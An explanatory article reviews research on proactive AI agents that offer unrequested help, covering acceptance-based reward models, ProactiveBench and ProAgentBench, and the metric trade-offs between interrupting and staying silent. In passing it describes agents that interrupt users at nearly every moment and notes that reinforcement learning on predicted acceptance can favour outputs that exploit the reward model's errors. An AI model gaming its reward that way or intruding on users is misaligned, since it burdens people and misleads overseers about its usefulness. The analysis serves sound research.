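# Training AI agents to anticipate unstated needs by predicting whether users will accept their suggestions

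## What it means to reward help that nobody asked for

A proactive agent is an AI agent that offers or starts help without an explicit request. Most assistants that run on large language models are reactive, meaning they wait for an instruction and then carry it out. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an email in which John proposes a meeting at Starbucks on October 9th at 3 p.m. With a reactive agent, the user reads the email and then types a request to add the meeting to the calendar. A proactive agent notices the email by itself and offers to schedule the meeting. It could also book the meeting unasked or stay silent.

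Which of these is right depends on information that isn't in the email, such as whether the user wants to see John or has already answered him by phone. Fixed rules work badly without that information. One alternative is to predict whether the user would accept a particular suggestion, and build the agent around that prediction.

The agent's input is an activity trace, a time-ordered record of what the user did and what happened on the device: keystrokes, pages opened, messages received. John's email is one entry in it. At each moment the agent either makes a proposal (one unprompted suggestion or offer of a task) or stays silent. A system that initiates contact is not necessarily proactive. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, exclude a reminder that the user set last week, because the user fixed the trigger in advance and left the system nothing to choose.

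Agents also differ in how far they go without being asked, which Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) call intervention depth in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*. They distinguish between preparing (checking the calendar for October 9th and showing nothing), suggesting (offering the booking for review) and executing (making the booking). Acceptance applies most clearly to suggestions. Silent preparation gives the user nothing to respond to, and after an unrequested booking, the closest sign of acceptance is that the user did not undo it.

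### Four outcomes and how to count them

Four outcomes are possible, depending on whether the user needed any help at a given moment (called "need" here) and whether the user would accept a proposal. Need matters most when the agent stays silent, because then there is no proposal to accept or refuse.

| Outcome | The agent | The user | With John's email | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted proposal | makes a proposal | says yes | The agent offers to book the meeting and the user agrees | True positive (TP) |
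| Refused proposal | makes a proposal | says no | The agent offers, but the user has no wish to meet John | False positive (FP) |
| Correct silence | stays silent | needed nothing | The meeting is already in the calendar | True negative (TN) |
| Missed need | stays silent | needed help | The user means to answer John and forgets | False negative (FN) |

The table does not show one awkward case separately. Suppose the user wants the meeting in the calendar, but the agent offers to book it for October 19th, which is the wrong date. The user refuses, although the need was real. Under the definitions in the 2024 version of Lu and colleagues' paper, this counts as a refused proposal like any other, and the unmet need is not counted.

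Four standard measures follow from the labels:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+TN+FN}\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of proposals that users accept. Recall is the number of accepted proposals divided by the sum of accepted proposals and needs the agent stayed silent about. Accuracy is the share of all moments in which the agent was right to make a proposal or stay silent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it falls closer to the lower of the two.

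Suppose a user needs help at 40 of 100 moments. An agent makes 50 proposals, of which the user accepts 30 and refuses 20, all 20 at moments when no help was needed. The agent also misses 10 needs and is correctly silent 40 times. Its precision is 60%, its recall 75%, its accuracy 70% and its F1 about 67%. A second agent makes a proposal at every moment and happens to get all 40 needs right. Its recall is 100%, and would be even if most of its proposals were poor, because recall here counts a need as missed only when the agent stays silent. Its precision is 40%, but its F1 is still 57%. Its accuracy is also 40%, lower than the 60% of an agent that never makes a proposal.

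F1 gives no direct credit for correct silence because TN does not appear in its formula. In ProactiveBench, the benchmark that Lu and colleagues built, "false-alarm rate" means the share of proposals that the user refuses, which is one minus precision. This rate is 40% for the first agent above, although the agent interrupted only 20 of the 60 moments (33%) when the user needed nothing.

### How a judgement becomes training

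A reward model scores another model's output. Developers train it to reproduce human judgements of many outputs, after which it can score outputs that no person has looked at. An acceptance reward model learns from accept and reject labels. It takes in an activity trace and a proposal, or the absence of one, and estimates whether the user would accept. This estimate is called the predicted acceptance. Given John's email, the model should score an offer to book the meeting high and an offer to look up the history of Starbucks low.

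The labels can come from annotators who read a stranger's trace and answer in that person's place. In *ProPerSim* (2025), the judge is a language model that simulates a user with one of 32 personas and a matching rating rubric.

Supervised fine-tuning, one of three training methods that recur in this field, continues a language model's training on examples of the wanted behaviour. The model reads a trace and learns to reproduce the example's answer piece by piece, whether that answer is an offer or a field left empty to indicate no offer.

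Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same trace, one better and one worse. For example, the better answer might be an offer to book John's meeting, and the worse one silence. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. DPO doesn't require a separate reward model, though one can be used to choose the better answer in each pair.

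Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers and favours those that score well. *RecThinker* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, explains that the model produces a group of answers for each input and GRPO normalises their rewards within the group. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

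GRPO can train a proactive agent without predicting whether users will accept its suggestions. *Perceive Before Reasoning* (2026) applies it to a phone agent after supervised fine-tuning. The procedure samples eight outputs for each case and keeps only the cases where some are right and others wrong, because GRPO learns by comparing rewards within the group and gets no training signal when all eight are equal. A fixed rule computes the reward by comparing each output with a known right answer. The rule credits an empty output when no intervention was needed and gives an unwanted intervention a net penalty.

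### Five uses of a predicted yes

Predicted acceptance can enter the building of an agent at five different points, and the word "reward" tends to blur them.

A model that predicts whether users will accept suggestions can be used simply to score an agent. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, ran 14 language models on ProactiveBench and scored their suggestions with the benchmark's acceptance reward model. A separate network with 1.16 million parameters decided when to call the language model and which files or pages to point it to. With this network, F1 rose for all 14 models, by 16.7 points on average. The language models themselves did not change, so the reward model was used only for scoring, although acceptance annotations supplied some of the small network's training labels. No live users responded to the suggestions, so the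 gain is only as trustworthy as the reward model's judgments.

A judgment about whether to accept a proposal can filter or shape training data. In the pipeline of Lu and colleagues, a simulated user accepts or rejects each proposal as the data are generated. If the simulated user accepts, the agent carries out the task and the simulation continues from the result. If the simulated user refuses, the simulation continues without the agent's help. The agent later trained on these records therefore learns from events that depended partly on the simulated user's decisions.

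The reward model can give feedback on a draft. For example, the agent drafts an offer to book John's meeting, the reward model predicts whether the user will accept it, and the agent can then revise or withdraw the offer before the user sees it. This changes that one output but not the agent's weights.

The predicted likelihood that a user will accept a suggestion can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to raise that score. *ProRL* (2026) does this for recommendations, using a simulator to estimate the probability that a user would accept each item.

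A model that predicts acceptance can also act as an intervention gate at run time, letting a proposal through only if its estimated probability of acceptance passes a threshold. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) bases its gate on estimates of need and acceptance together.

Work described as "reward-driven" often goes no further than the first two or three of these. In *Proactive Agent*, for example, Lu and colleagues trained a reward model to score agents and comment on drafts, but the agents learned by supervised fine-tuning. The difference matters because prediction errors have different effects in each use. If the predictions are used to evaluate agents, bias makes the rankings wrong but leaves the agents unchanged. Bias is worse in a reward for reinforcement learning, because training favors outputs that score well, including those that score well by mistake. If the predictions are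 used to decide which proposals to show, they need to be calibrated, meaning that users should accept about 70% of the proposals given a 70% chance of acceptance. Otherwise the threshold won't correspond to the chance of acceptance its designer intended.

### The price of an interruption

The question of when software should offer unrequested help is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, describes LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened in Outlook and estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. It was designed for messages like John's. Its text classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for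 the user to check.

Horvitz's rule for choosing is to compare expected utilities. Write $p$ for the probability that the user has the goal in question, $A$ for acting, $G$ for the goal, and $\neg$ for "not". Each combination of action and goal has a utility $u$, and

$$EU(\text{act})=p\,u(A,G)+(1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(\text{wait})=p\,u(\neg A,G)+(1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G).$$

The program should act when the first sum is larger, which happens once $p$ passes a threshold that depends on the situation. If the user is deep in other work, an unwanted offer does more harm, so $u(A,\neg G)$ falls and the threshold rises. If the user is in a hurry, a missed need does more harm and the threshold falls. Asking is a third option with its own utilities. It is usually less harmful than an unwanted action and less useful than a wanted one, so it tends to be the best choice when $p$ is in the middle range.

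LookOut's $p$ is the probability of a need, and does not depend on how good a particular proposal is. The way it learned is also worth noticing. If the user opened the calendar within a set time after reading a message, LookOut stored the message as relevant. It could therefore discover needs at moments when it had itself stayed silent, which a record of accepted and refused proposals cannot reveal. (It could not discover a meeting that the user forgot.)

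For a long time this work had little influence on language-model agents. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, Tao An's 2026 survey in Transactions on Machine Learning Research, describes two lines of research that have barely cited each other. Studies of interruptibility from 1999 to 2017 analysed the cost of interrupting with some rigour, but lacked capable agents. Research from 2024 to 2026 has capable agents but has rediscovered the cost only in pieces, such as a penalty for false alarms, cognitive load or computing expense. The survey brings both together under one rule, that an agent should intervene if and only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected cost of interrupting.

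The 2024 version of *Proactive Agent* supports An's claim, since none of its 42 references is to Horvitz. Newer papers have begun to credit him. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), which is about agents in group chats, traces the question of when an agent should speak back to him. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) restates his principle for programming assistants and suggests estimating how disruptive an interruption would be from signs such as idle time, the pace of edits and recent dismissals.

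### Why a yes is attractive, and why it may mislead

Nobody has settled on what to reward when an agent offers unrequested help, because general assistance has no validated short-term outcome that could serve as a shared reward for reinforcement learning. Mobile-health researchers do have such an outcome, so they can learn when to send a prompt by randomising the timing and checking the outcome.

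User acceptance is an appealing basis for rewarding unrequested help. It leaves the judgment to the user. If the user does not want to meet John, an offer to arrange the meeting was a bad one, whatever the designer thinks of the value of meetings. Acceptance is also easy to label, since an annotator only has to answer yes or no, while Horvitz's rule requires a utility for every outcome. It can also penalize interruption, provided that the scoring counts correct silence as a success, as ProactiveBench does. A busy user will turn down even a sensible offer, so a refusal already reflects some of the burden of being interrupted.

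A reward based on acceptance measures the harm of unwanted suggestions only crudely, because a refusal looks the same whether the suggestion was easy to dismiss or broke an hour's concentration. Some of the harm also comes later. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated bad experiences lead people to ignore suggestions or switch proactive features off. Users who have switched the agent off have no more suggestions to refuse, so they drop out of the acceptance figures.

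A user's acceptance also does little to guarantee that a suggestion will help. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) measures acceptance and success separately. A simulated user accepts a plan if it believes the plan will accomplish one of its goals, while success depends on whether the goal is actually reached. A user can easily accept a plan that fails, for example by agreeing to a 3 p.m. meeting with John, which the agent then books, when both have overlooked a train at 2:45. Accepting one booking also doesn't authorise the next. Tang and colleagues keep permission in a separate ledger that ordinary acceptance cannot change, and they treat acceptance as an observation to interpret rather than something a system should automatically maximise.

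Their most serious objection is that an agent can see when a user refuses its help, but when it stays silent, it can't tell whether the user needed any. If the reward is visible acceptance, training favours suggestions that users are likely to accept. John's email names a day, an hour and a place, so the user will probably accept an offer to book it. An email that says only "we should talk before the deadline" might call for more help, but an agent rewarded for a high acceptance rate does better by ignoring it. Annotators can correct for this in a dataset by also judging the moments when the agent stayed silent. A deployed agent has no annotator, so it would have to interrupt the user to find out whether its silence was right.

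## Proactive Agent: a reward model trained on accepted and rejected suggestions

Lu and colleagues first posted *Proactive Agent* in October 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They had people judge both an agent's proposals and the times it made none, and trained a reward model on those judgments. They also built a simulator to produce training data for agents. ProactiveBench combines the data, the reward model and the scoring scripts.

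### From keystrokes to sentences

The team first recorded ordinary computer use with monitoring software they built on ActivityWatch, an open-source program that logs which window is active, which web pages are open and whether anyone is at the keyboard. Their data also include key presses, mouse clicks and clipboard contents. In one sample record, which covers about ten seconds in a web browser, the user left-clicks, types "swift ui liebiao" ("liebiao" is Chinese for "list") and presses Enter.

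Language models read such fragments badly, so the software merges related fragments into segments, and a language model rewrites each segment as a sentence. In one finished sample, a person opens a browser tab and goes to Google, switches to a code editor three seconds later, and has still done nothing there after another four seconds. At these three events, an agent offered first to go through the person's search history, then to open a new terminal, and then to help with the coding in case the person had writer's block, and the paper labels all three proposals as refused.

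The raw record includes a duration and a flag for whether the person was away from the keyboard, but the rewritten event keeps only a time and a sentence. The agent can still work out the gaps between events, but not how haltingly someone typed during one, which might have helped it tell whether a programmer was stuck or busy.

### A simulated person at a simulated desk

Lu and colleagues used the real traces as reference examples for the simulator and as test data. They generated every training example for the agents by simulation.

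The simulation begins with jobs that human annotators wrote down. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, expands these into many more jobs in coding, writing and daily life. For each job, it lists the items involved, such as a browser or a development kit, then fills in details such as the date and the state of each item. It also writes example events in the style of the real traces. This produced 136 scenarios with about 50 events each, for a total of 6,790 events (2,275 for coding, 2,354 for writing and 2,161 for daily life).

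GPT-4o also plays the user in each scenario. It describes what the user does next to complete the job, and the simulated environment turns that description into events one at a time, guided by a few randomly chosen example events. After each event, the environment updates the state of the files, pages and programs involved. The instructions call for an occasional failure or surprise. The agent reads each new event, adds it to its memory, and decides whether to propose a task. If the user accepts, the agent carries out the task with the scenario's tools, such as a file system or a smart light switch, until it finishes or the user interrupts.

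The prompt used to generate scenarios may have tilted the data towards helping. It asks for realistic situations in which a user might need assistance from an AI assistant, but an agent also has to learn to leave users alone when they don't need help, and the prompt doesn't ask for such cases. The published counts don't show how many of the 6,790 events called for silence, so the size of any tilt is unknown.

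### The reward as a formula

Lu and colleagues write the agent as a function:

$$P_t=f_\theta(E_t,A_t,S_t)$$

Here $E_t$ is the latest event, such as an arriving email. $A_t$ is the user's activity, including any chat with the agent, and $S_t$ is the state of the environment, such as the files and open pages. $\theta$ is the model's weights. The output $P_t$ is a proposal, or $\varnothing$ if the agent stays silent.

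The user's answer is $R_t=g(P_t,A_t,S_t)$, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. A user can't literally accept a silence, so the definition needs a second variable, $N_t$, which is 1 if the user needs help at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$R_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P_t\neq\varnothing \text{ and the user accepts } P_t\\ 1 & \text{if } P_t=\varnothing \text{ and } N_t=0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

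and the goal is to choose weights that maximise the average reward:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R_t]$$

An agent therefore earns the same reward for correctly staying silent as for making a proposal that the user accepts. The average of $R_t$ over a set of events is the agent's accuracy, which matters below because the paper ranks agents by F1.

Let $q$ be the probability that the user would accept the agent's best proposal, and $n$ the probability that the user needs any help. Under the formula, the expected reward is $q$ for speaking and $1-n$ for staying silent, so the agent should speak when $q>1-n$. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user needs help, and the user would accept the agent's best proposal in half of those cases and never otherwise. The expected reward is then 0.3 for speaking and 0.4 for staying silent, so the agent should stay silent even though the user probably needs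 help.

Unlike Horvitz's rule, Proactive Agent's rule uses fixed scores. A refused proposal and a missed need both score zero, whether the user was idly browsing or ten minutes from a deadline.

### Who said yes

To get labels, the team had nine language models each predict a task for every event. They converted the predictions to vectors and kept the five with the smallest total cosine distance, in effect the five most similar in meaning. This removes nonsense, but it would also drop a good prediction that only one model made.

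Three annotators, all computer science students, then read the trace and ticked the tasks they would want, or ticked "reject all", and the majority vote set the label. For some events, they instead chose between two options to indicate whether the situation called for help. This produced 1,760 labelled entries, with 1,640 used for training and 120 for testing.

In one entry showing a missed need, a person taking notes on sustainable branding looks at loungewear on the website of a brand called Katla and writes down something about its prices. The agent offers nothing. All three annotators marked the silence as wrong. The entry records that the person needed help, but not what help they needed.

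The "reject all" box combines different reasons for rejecting suggestions. In the paper's definition, an annotator ticks it when the events imply no task the user might assign, so that $N_t=0$. The instructions were broader, telling annotators to tick it if none of the five tasks was appropriate or if they would rather not have the agent disturb them now. An annotator who wanted help with something other than the five tasks would tick the same box as one who wanted no help. Whether the dataset records a need therefore depends partly on how well nine language models guessed what the user wanted.

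### Testing the reward model

The reward model is a fine-tuned copy of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Its instructions are to judge as the user would, to accept an empty proposal if no task is needed, and to limit interruptions by accepting only valuable tasks. It writes a short first-person thought and then the word "accepted" or "rejected". The annotators supplied only the verdicts, and GPT-4o later wrote explanations for them. Training took about an hour and a half on eight A100 processors.

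Lu and colleagues compared the reward model's predictions with the annotators' majority vote on the 120 test entries, and did the same for four models without this training. The published percentages are consistent with four groups of 30 entries each, so the table below gives them as counts.

| Judge | Agrees that silence missed a need | Agrees that silence was correct | Agrees that a wanted proposal is good | Agrees that an unneeded proposal is bad | F1 |
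|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 67.04% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 63.24% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 24 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 58.46% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 10 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 67.48% |
| Trained reward model | 24 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 91.80% |

GPT-4o accepted 119 of the 120 test entries, including every unneeded proposal and nearly every silence, so it agreed with people on none of the unneeded proposals. Its F1 of 67% is about what a judge would score by accepting everything (66.7%). It could give fluent reasons for a verdict while failing to recognize when a person would rather be left alone. GPT-4o is now an old model, but this result should still worry anyone who wants to use a general-purpose model as a stand-in for a user.

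The trained model does far better, agreeing with people in 110 of 120 cases (91.67%), the same rate the paper reports for the annotators themselves. All ten errors involved silence rather than proposals. In six, the model accepted silence when people thought the user needed help, and in four it rejected silence that people thought was fine.

These scores are imprecise because the test set is small. Agreement on 110 of 120 entries is compatible with a true rate from about 85% to 95%, and a perfect score on 30 unneeded proposals is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. Lu and colleagues also describe splitting the entries at random between training and test sets. Unless they kept whole traces together, neighbouring moments from the same person's afternoon could be in both sets, which would make the test easier.

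The paper's definitions of the four groups in the test also leave out bad proposals made when the user did need something. The groups are missed needs, correct silences, accepted proposals, and proposals made when the user needed nothing. If the 120 entries follow those definitions, the perfect score on refusals shows that the model recognises help the user doesn't need, but not whether it can recognise the wrong help, such as an offer to book John's meeting on the wrong day.

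In one sample, the user has spent nearly three minutes searching for remote-working software, scrolling through results and clicking on several. The agent offers nothing, and the reward model approves, partly because the user hasn't "indicated a need for assistance". But nobody in these traces indicates a need for assistance, and a reward model that treats the lack of a request as evidence of no need will tend to miss unstated needs. This is only one example, though it is consistent with the six missed needs that the model approved.

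Proposals can also be scored without a trained judge. *ProEvent* (2026) notes that FingerTip, a 2025 dataset, measures how close in meaning the agent's prediction is to a recorded correct answer. This avoids relying on a fallible judge but penalises good suggestions that differ from the recorded one, whereas the reward model can accept several different suggestions for the same event.

### What the agents learned

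The team fine-tuned two small models, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on the 6,790 simulated events. Training ran for three passes over the data and took about two hours on eight A100s. Given a trace, each model learned to write the purpose of the user's last action, its own reasoning, a proposed task or "null", and a message to the user.

The agents were trained by supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, so no training step directly maximised $\mathbb{E}[R_t]$, the quantity a good agent would maximise. The reward model's influence came through the simulated data and then through the grading. One advantage is that the agents had no chance to search for proposals that exploit the reward model's errors. However, they would pick up whatever habit of speaking or staying silent the training examples contained.

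In testing, every agent received the same instructions, including one to offer help only when necessary, and the reward model graded the results without human graders. Because the reward model had also helped shape the training data, an agent trained on that data could have learned to make suggestions the reward model accepts. This would give it an advantage over GPT-4o that might not carry over to real users.

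Training raised the Qwen model's F1 score from 60.74% to 66.47% and the LLaMA model's from 55.06% to 66.25%, compared with 64.60% for GPT-4o. About half of the trained agents' proposals were still rejected. Lu and colleagues say that the models tend to give as much help as possible rather than the help the user needs.

### How often the agents spoke

The paper doesn't report how many proposals each agent made, but its percentages are precise enough to work this out. The paper gives the size of the test set as 233 events, while the project's evaluation page, *ProactiveBench*, gives 227. On 227 events, the published figures for seven of the eight agents fit whole-number counts (to within a rounding slip for GPT-4o-mini). For example, the trained Qwen model's published figures are consistent with 223 proposals, of which the judge accepted 111 and refused 112, and 4 events where the model was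 correctly silent. These counts give a precision of 111/223 = 49.78%, an accuracy of 115/227 = 50.66%, and a recall of 100%.

The untrained LLaMA model is the exception, because its figures imply 228 proposals, which is impossible with 227 events but is consistent with 233. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages, while the accuracy and F1 columns come from the paper.

| Agent | Accepted proposals | Refused proposals | Correct silences | Missed needs | Accuracy | F1 |
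|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79 | 145 | 3 | 0 | 36.12% | 52.15% |
| GPT-4o | 104 | 112 | 9 | 2 | 49.78% | 64.60% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 93 | 112 | 20 | 2 | 49.78% | 62.00% |
| Claude-3-Sonnet | 25 | 42 | 94 | 66 | 52.42% | 31.65% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B (233 events) | 87 | 141 | 4 | 1 | 39.06% | 55.06% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, trained | 105 | 106 | 15 | 1 | 52.86% | 66.25% |
| Qwen2-7B | 99 | 126 | 0 | 2 | 43.61% | 60.74% |
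| Qwen2-7B, trained | 111 | 112 | 4 | 0 | 50.66% | 66.47% |

The winning agent made proposals at 223 of 227 moments, compared with 225 before training, but the judge accepted 12 more of them. The LLaMA model went from making proposals at 98% of events to 93%, though most of its gain also came from better proposals. The false-alarm rate fell for both models mostly because their suggestions improved, since they still interrupted nearly as often as before.

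Claude-3-Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2024, made only 67 proposals and stayed silent 160 times, 94 of them correctly. Its accuracy, which is the paper's stated objective, was higher than the trained Qwen model's by four events, too few to call either agent better. The two agents are still at opposite ends of the paper's ranking. Claude-3-Sonnet's F1 was less than half as high because F1 excludes the 94 correct silences and penalizes all 66 missed needs.

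The false-alarm rate is misleading in the same way. It is 62.69% for Claude-3-Sonnet and 50.22% for the trained Qwen model, which makes Claude-3-Sonnet look more intrusive. But if every refusal came at a moment when the user needed nothing, the Qwen model interrupted 112 of 116 such moments (97%), while Claude-3-Sonnet interrupted 42 of 136 (31%).

An agent that never made a suggestion might even have had the highest accuracy. The judge approved of Claude-3-Sonnet's silence at 94 moments. An always-silent agent would get the same 94 approvals and would need only 27 more from the other 67 moments to beat every agent in the table. The judge rejected Claude-3-Sonnet's offers at 42 of those 67, but the published figures can't confirm that a silent agent would have won, because rejecting an offer doesn't mean the judge would have approved of silence.

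Claude-3-Sonnet's accuracy is open to question because it rests mostly on verdicts about silence, where the reward model made all its mistakes. However, those mistakes ran in both directions. If the error rates from the 120 test entries carry over, about 93 of Claude-3-Sonnet's 160 silences would be correct, almost the same as the 94 that the reward model counted.

In the main text, Lu and colleagues describe recall as including cases where the agent correctly stays silent, but the formula in their appendix excludes those cases, and the published numbers match the formula.

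It is also unclear where the test events came from. The paper presents them as collected from real users, but the project's data page, *Data Overview*, describes the test data as a mixture of generated and manually collected material. The results therefore may not cleanly test whether training on simulated people transfers to real ones. ProAgentBench later approached that question with records of real computer use.

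### Three offers, and a second opinion

The highest scores in the paper come from an untrained model, not the trained agents. The model could make up to three suggestions at once, and the result counted as accepted if the judge accepted any of them. For GPT-4o-mini, this raised precision from 35% to 65%. Lu and colleagues also tried showing the agent the reward model's assessment of its draft before it gave a final answer. The proposal counts here are again inferred from the percentages, and all but the first row fit 233 events.

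| GPT-4o-mini | Moments with a proposal | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion | 224 of 227 | 35.28% | 36.12% | 52.15% |
| Up to three suggestions | 222 of 233 | 65.32% | 66.52% | 78.80% |
| One suggestion, with feedback | 96 of 233 | 63.54% | 63.95% | 59.22% |
| Up to three, with feedback | 228 of 233 | 65.35% | 66.09% | 79.05% |

The gain from three suggestions needs no improvement in the agent's judgment. If each suggestion independently had a 35% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of three succeeds would be

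$$1-0.65^3\approx 73\%.$$

The observed 65% is lower, presumably because suggestions for the same event tend to fail together, as when the user wants no help. The shortfall is larger for the other models. By the same calculation, GPT-4o should have reached 86% but got 64%, and LLaMA-3.1-8B should have reached 76% but got 53%. LLaMA-3.1-8B made a proposal at every one of the 233 events.

Precision rose by 30 points while GPT-4o-mini interrupted almost exactly as often as before, but the user now had up to three suggestions to read at each interruption. The team capped the number at three to limit that burden, but the score does not account for it. Two rejected suggestions do not lower the score if the judge accepts the third. A designer who optimizes for acceptance and can choose the number of options will therefore tend to offer menus, whether or not users like them.

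Feedback instead made the models offer fewer proposals. GPT-4o-mini went from making one at nearly every event to making one at 96 of 233. The judge approved its silence at 88 of the other 137 events and counted 49 as missed needs. LLaMA-3.1-8B dropped from 228 proposals to about 174, and GPT-4o from 216 to roughly 114. Precision rose in every case, which isn't surprising because the feedback on the draft came from the same judge that graded the final answer.

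Whether the feedback helped depends once more on the measure. Accuracy rose for all three models. F1 rose for GPT-4o-mini but fell for GPT-4o, from 64.60% to 56.00%. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the text of the published version reports a marked improvement in F1, while the table beside it shows a slight fall, from 55.06% to 54.81%. The 2024 version by Lu and colleagues suggests how this happened. There the results table gives the untrained LLaMA model 44.78%, so that 54.81% really was an improvement. The baseline later changed and the sentence apparently stayed. (That earlier version had trouble of its own, since its introduction already gave the newer LLaMA scores and its text put the best Qwen result at 66.07% instead of 66.47%.)

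Combining three suggestions with feedback removed most of the restraint that feedback alone had produced. GPT-4o-mini made suggestions at 228 of 233 events and GPT-4o at 218, and neither model's score differed much from its score with three suggestions alone. Only LLaMA-3.1-8B clearly improved, from an F1 of 69.10% to 74.76%, and it also stayed silent more often than the other two. Having several attempts seems to encourage an agent to keep trying after negative feedback, whereas an agent with one attempt gives up.

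### What a refusal leaves out

$R_t$ is zero both when the user wants no help and when the agent offers the wrong help, so a refusal doesn't show whether the agent should keep quiet or suggest something better. When the agents made a single suggestion, they mostly responded to criticism by keeping quiet.

The zero covers both poor offers and interruptions. Of the four failures the paper lists, three are mainly failures to find the right offer. When a user switched to a code editor, GPT-4o-mini replied with a general invitation to ask for coding tips, which isn't a task. When a user searched for how to make text fade in and out in JavaScript, it proposed compiling a list of resources on advanced topics, which was too vague and more than it could do. GPT-4o responded to a newly created file with tips on managing files. The fourth failure was an interruption. A user opened a web page to check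 a fade effect, and GPT-4o offered to troubleshoot it before anyone knew whether it worked.

Good and bad offers can also be very similar. In one case that the paper presents as a success, a user who is integrating a payment service searches for a tutorial on OAuth, a login standard. GPT-4o stays silent because the user is making progress, while the trained LLaMA model offers to summarise the search results and recommend tutorials. That offer resembles the list of JavaScript resources, which counts as a failure. For the user searching for remote-working software, the reward model preferred no offer. Each verdict is defensible by itself, but together they suggest that predicting them would require an agent to know much more about the user than a search query.

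Need isn't a fixed property of an event in these results either. The judge approved of Claude-3-Sonnet's silence at 94 events, and it accepted a proposal from GPT-4o-mini, which had three suggestions and feedback, at 149. These total 243, but the test had only 233 events, so if both agents faced the same events, the judge approved of silence and also accepted a proposal for at least ten of them. Similarly, a person who is managing well enough may still accept a decent offer, which doesn't show that they needed anything beforehand. But $R_t$ is defined as if need were settled before the agent speaks, and under the labelling rule any accepted proposal counts as evidence of a need.

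The live demonstration that Lu and colleagues released shows each proposal as a small notification, which the user can click, dismiss or ignore. Clicking accepts the proposal. Dismissing it counts as a rejection, and the agent then tries a different kind of proposal. Ignoring it counts as a sign that the user is busy, and the agent then makes fewer proposals for a while. These readings are guesses, since a person may well dismiss a notification because they are busy. But they allow for a good offer that came at a bad time, whereas the reward model, trained only on "accepted" and "rejected", has no separate label for that case.

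## ProAgentBench: learning from records of real computer use

Lu and colleagues' agents learned from simulated people. For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead recorded volunteers using their own computers for a month, collecting more than 500 hours of use. Most of the volunteers were late undergraduates or master's students, in subjects from computer science to translation.

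ProAgentBench treats a person opening an AI assistant as the sign that they needed help. The recordings contain no acceptances or refusals to learn from, because nobody in them received an unrequested offer.

### From screenshots to moments of need

A program called LifeTrace took a screenshot every second and logged the active application and window title. Unlike Lu and colleagues' ActivityWatch software, it did not log key presses or clicks. A new event began whenever the person switched to another application or window. The team dropped events shorter than three seconds and reviewed those longer than an hour, which left 28,528 events.

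Qwen3-VL-Plus, a model that processes images as well as text, then examined up to six screenshots from each event, the first three and the last three. It classified each event by whether the person was using an AI assistant and, if so, copied the conversation. The team used the 7,222 events that qualified, about a quarter of the total, as the moments of need. For comparison, they picked moments when the person was doing something similar without using an assistant. They left out idle stretches, which would have made the test too easy.

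The benchmark has two tasks. In the "when" task, the agent sees the last five minutes of activity and decides whether the person needs help now. In the "how" task, it predicts what the person went on to ask. The agent is scored on whether it picks the right category out of 16, such as translation or coding, and on how close its prediction is in meaning to the real question. It gets no credit for useful help that the person didn't ask for.

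The published scores of the untrained models imply that users needed help at half of the test moments. An agent that always answered yes would therefore reach 50% accuracy and an F1 of 66.7%. Untrained LLaMA-3.1-8B has the same F1, with 57.3% accuracy. The most accurate untrained model, DeepSeek-V3.2, reached 64.4% accuracy.

Asking models to reason step by step often made their predictions worse. In one case, a person was browsing with several tabs open and didn't need help. The model predicted this correctly when it answered directly, but when it reasoned first, it inferred that so many tabs might cause "information overload" and predicted that the person needed help.

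### Training on real and synthetic records

Tang and colleagues compared sources of training data by fine-tuning two small models on 741 real examples and, separately, on 741 examples that a language model had generated using an earlier research group's method. They tested all the fine-tuned models on real records.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy (when) | Precision (when) | Recall (when) | Right category (how) |
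|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | none | 57.3% | 54.7% | 85.7% | 32.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | synthetic | 62.1% | 58.3% | 86.2% | 34.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | real | 74.0% | 71.2% | 87.4% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | none | 51.7% | 50.9% | 94.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | synthetic | 54.8% | 52.6% | 92.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | real | 63.5% | 60.2% | 89.5% | 41.8% |

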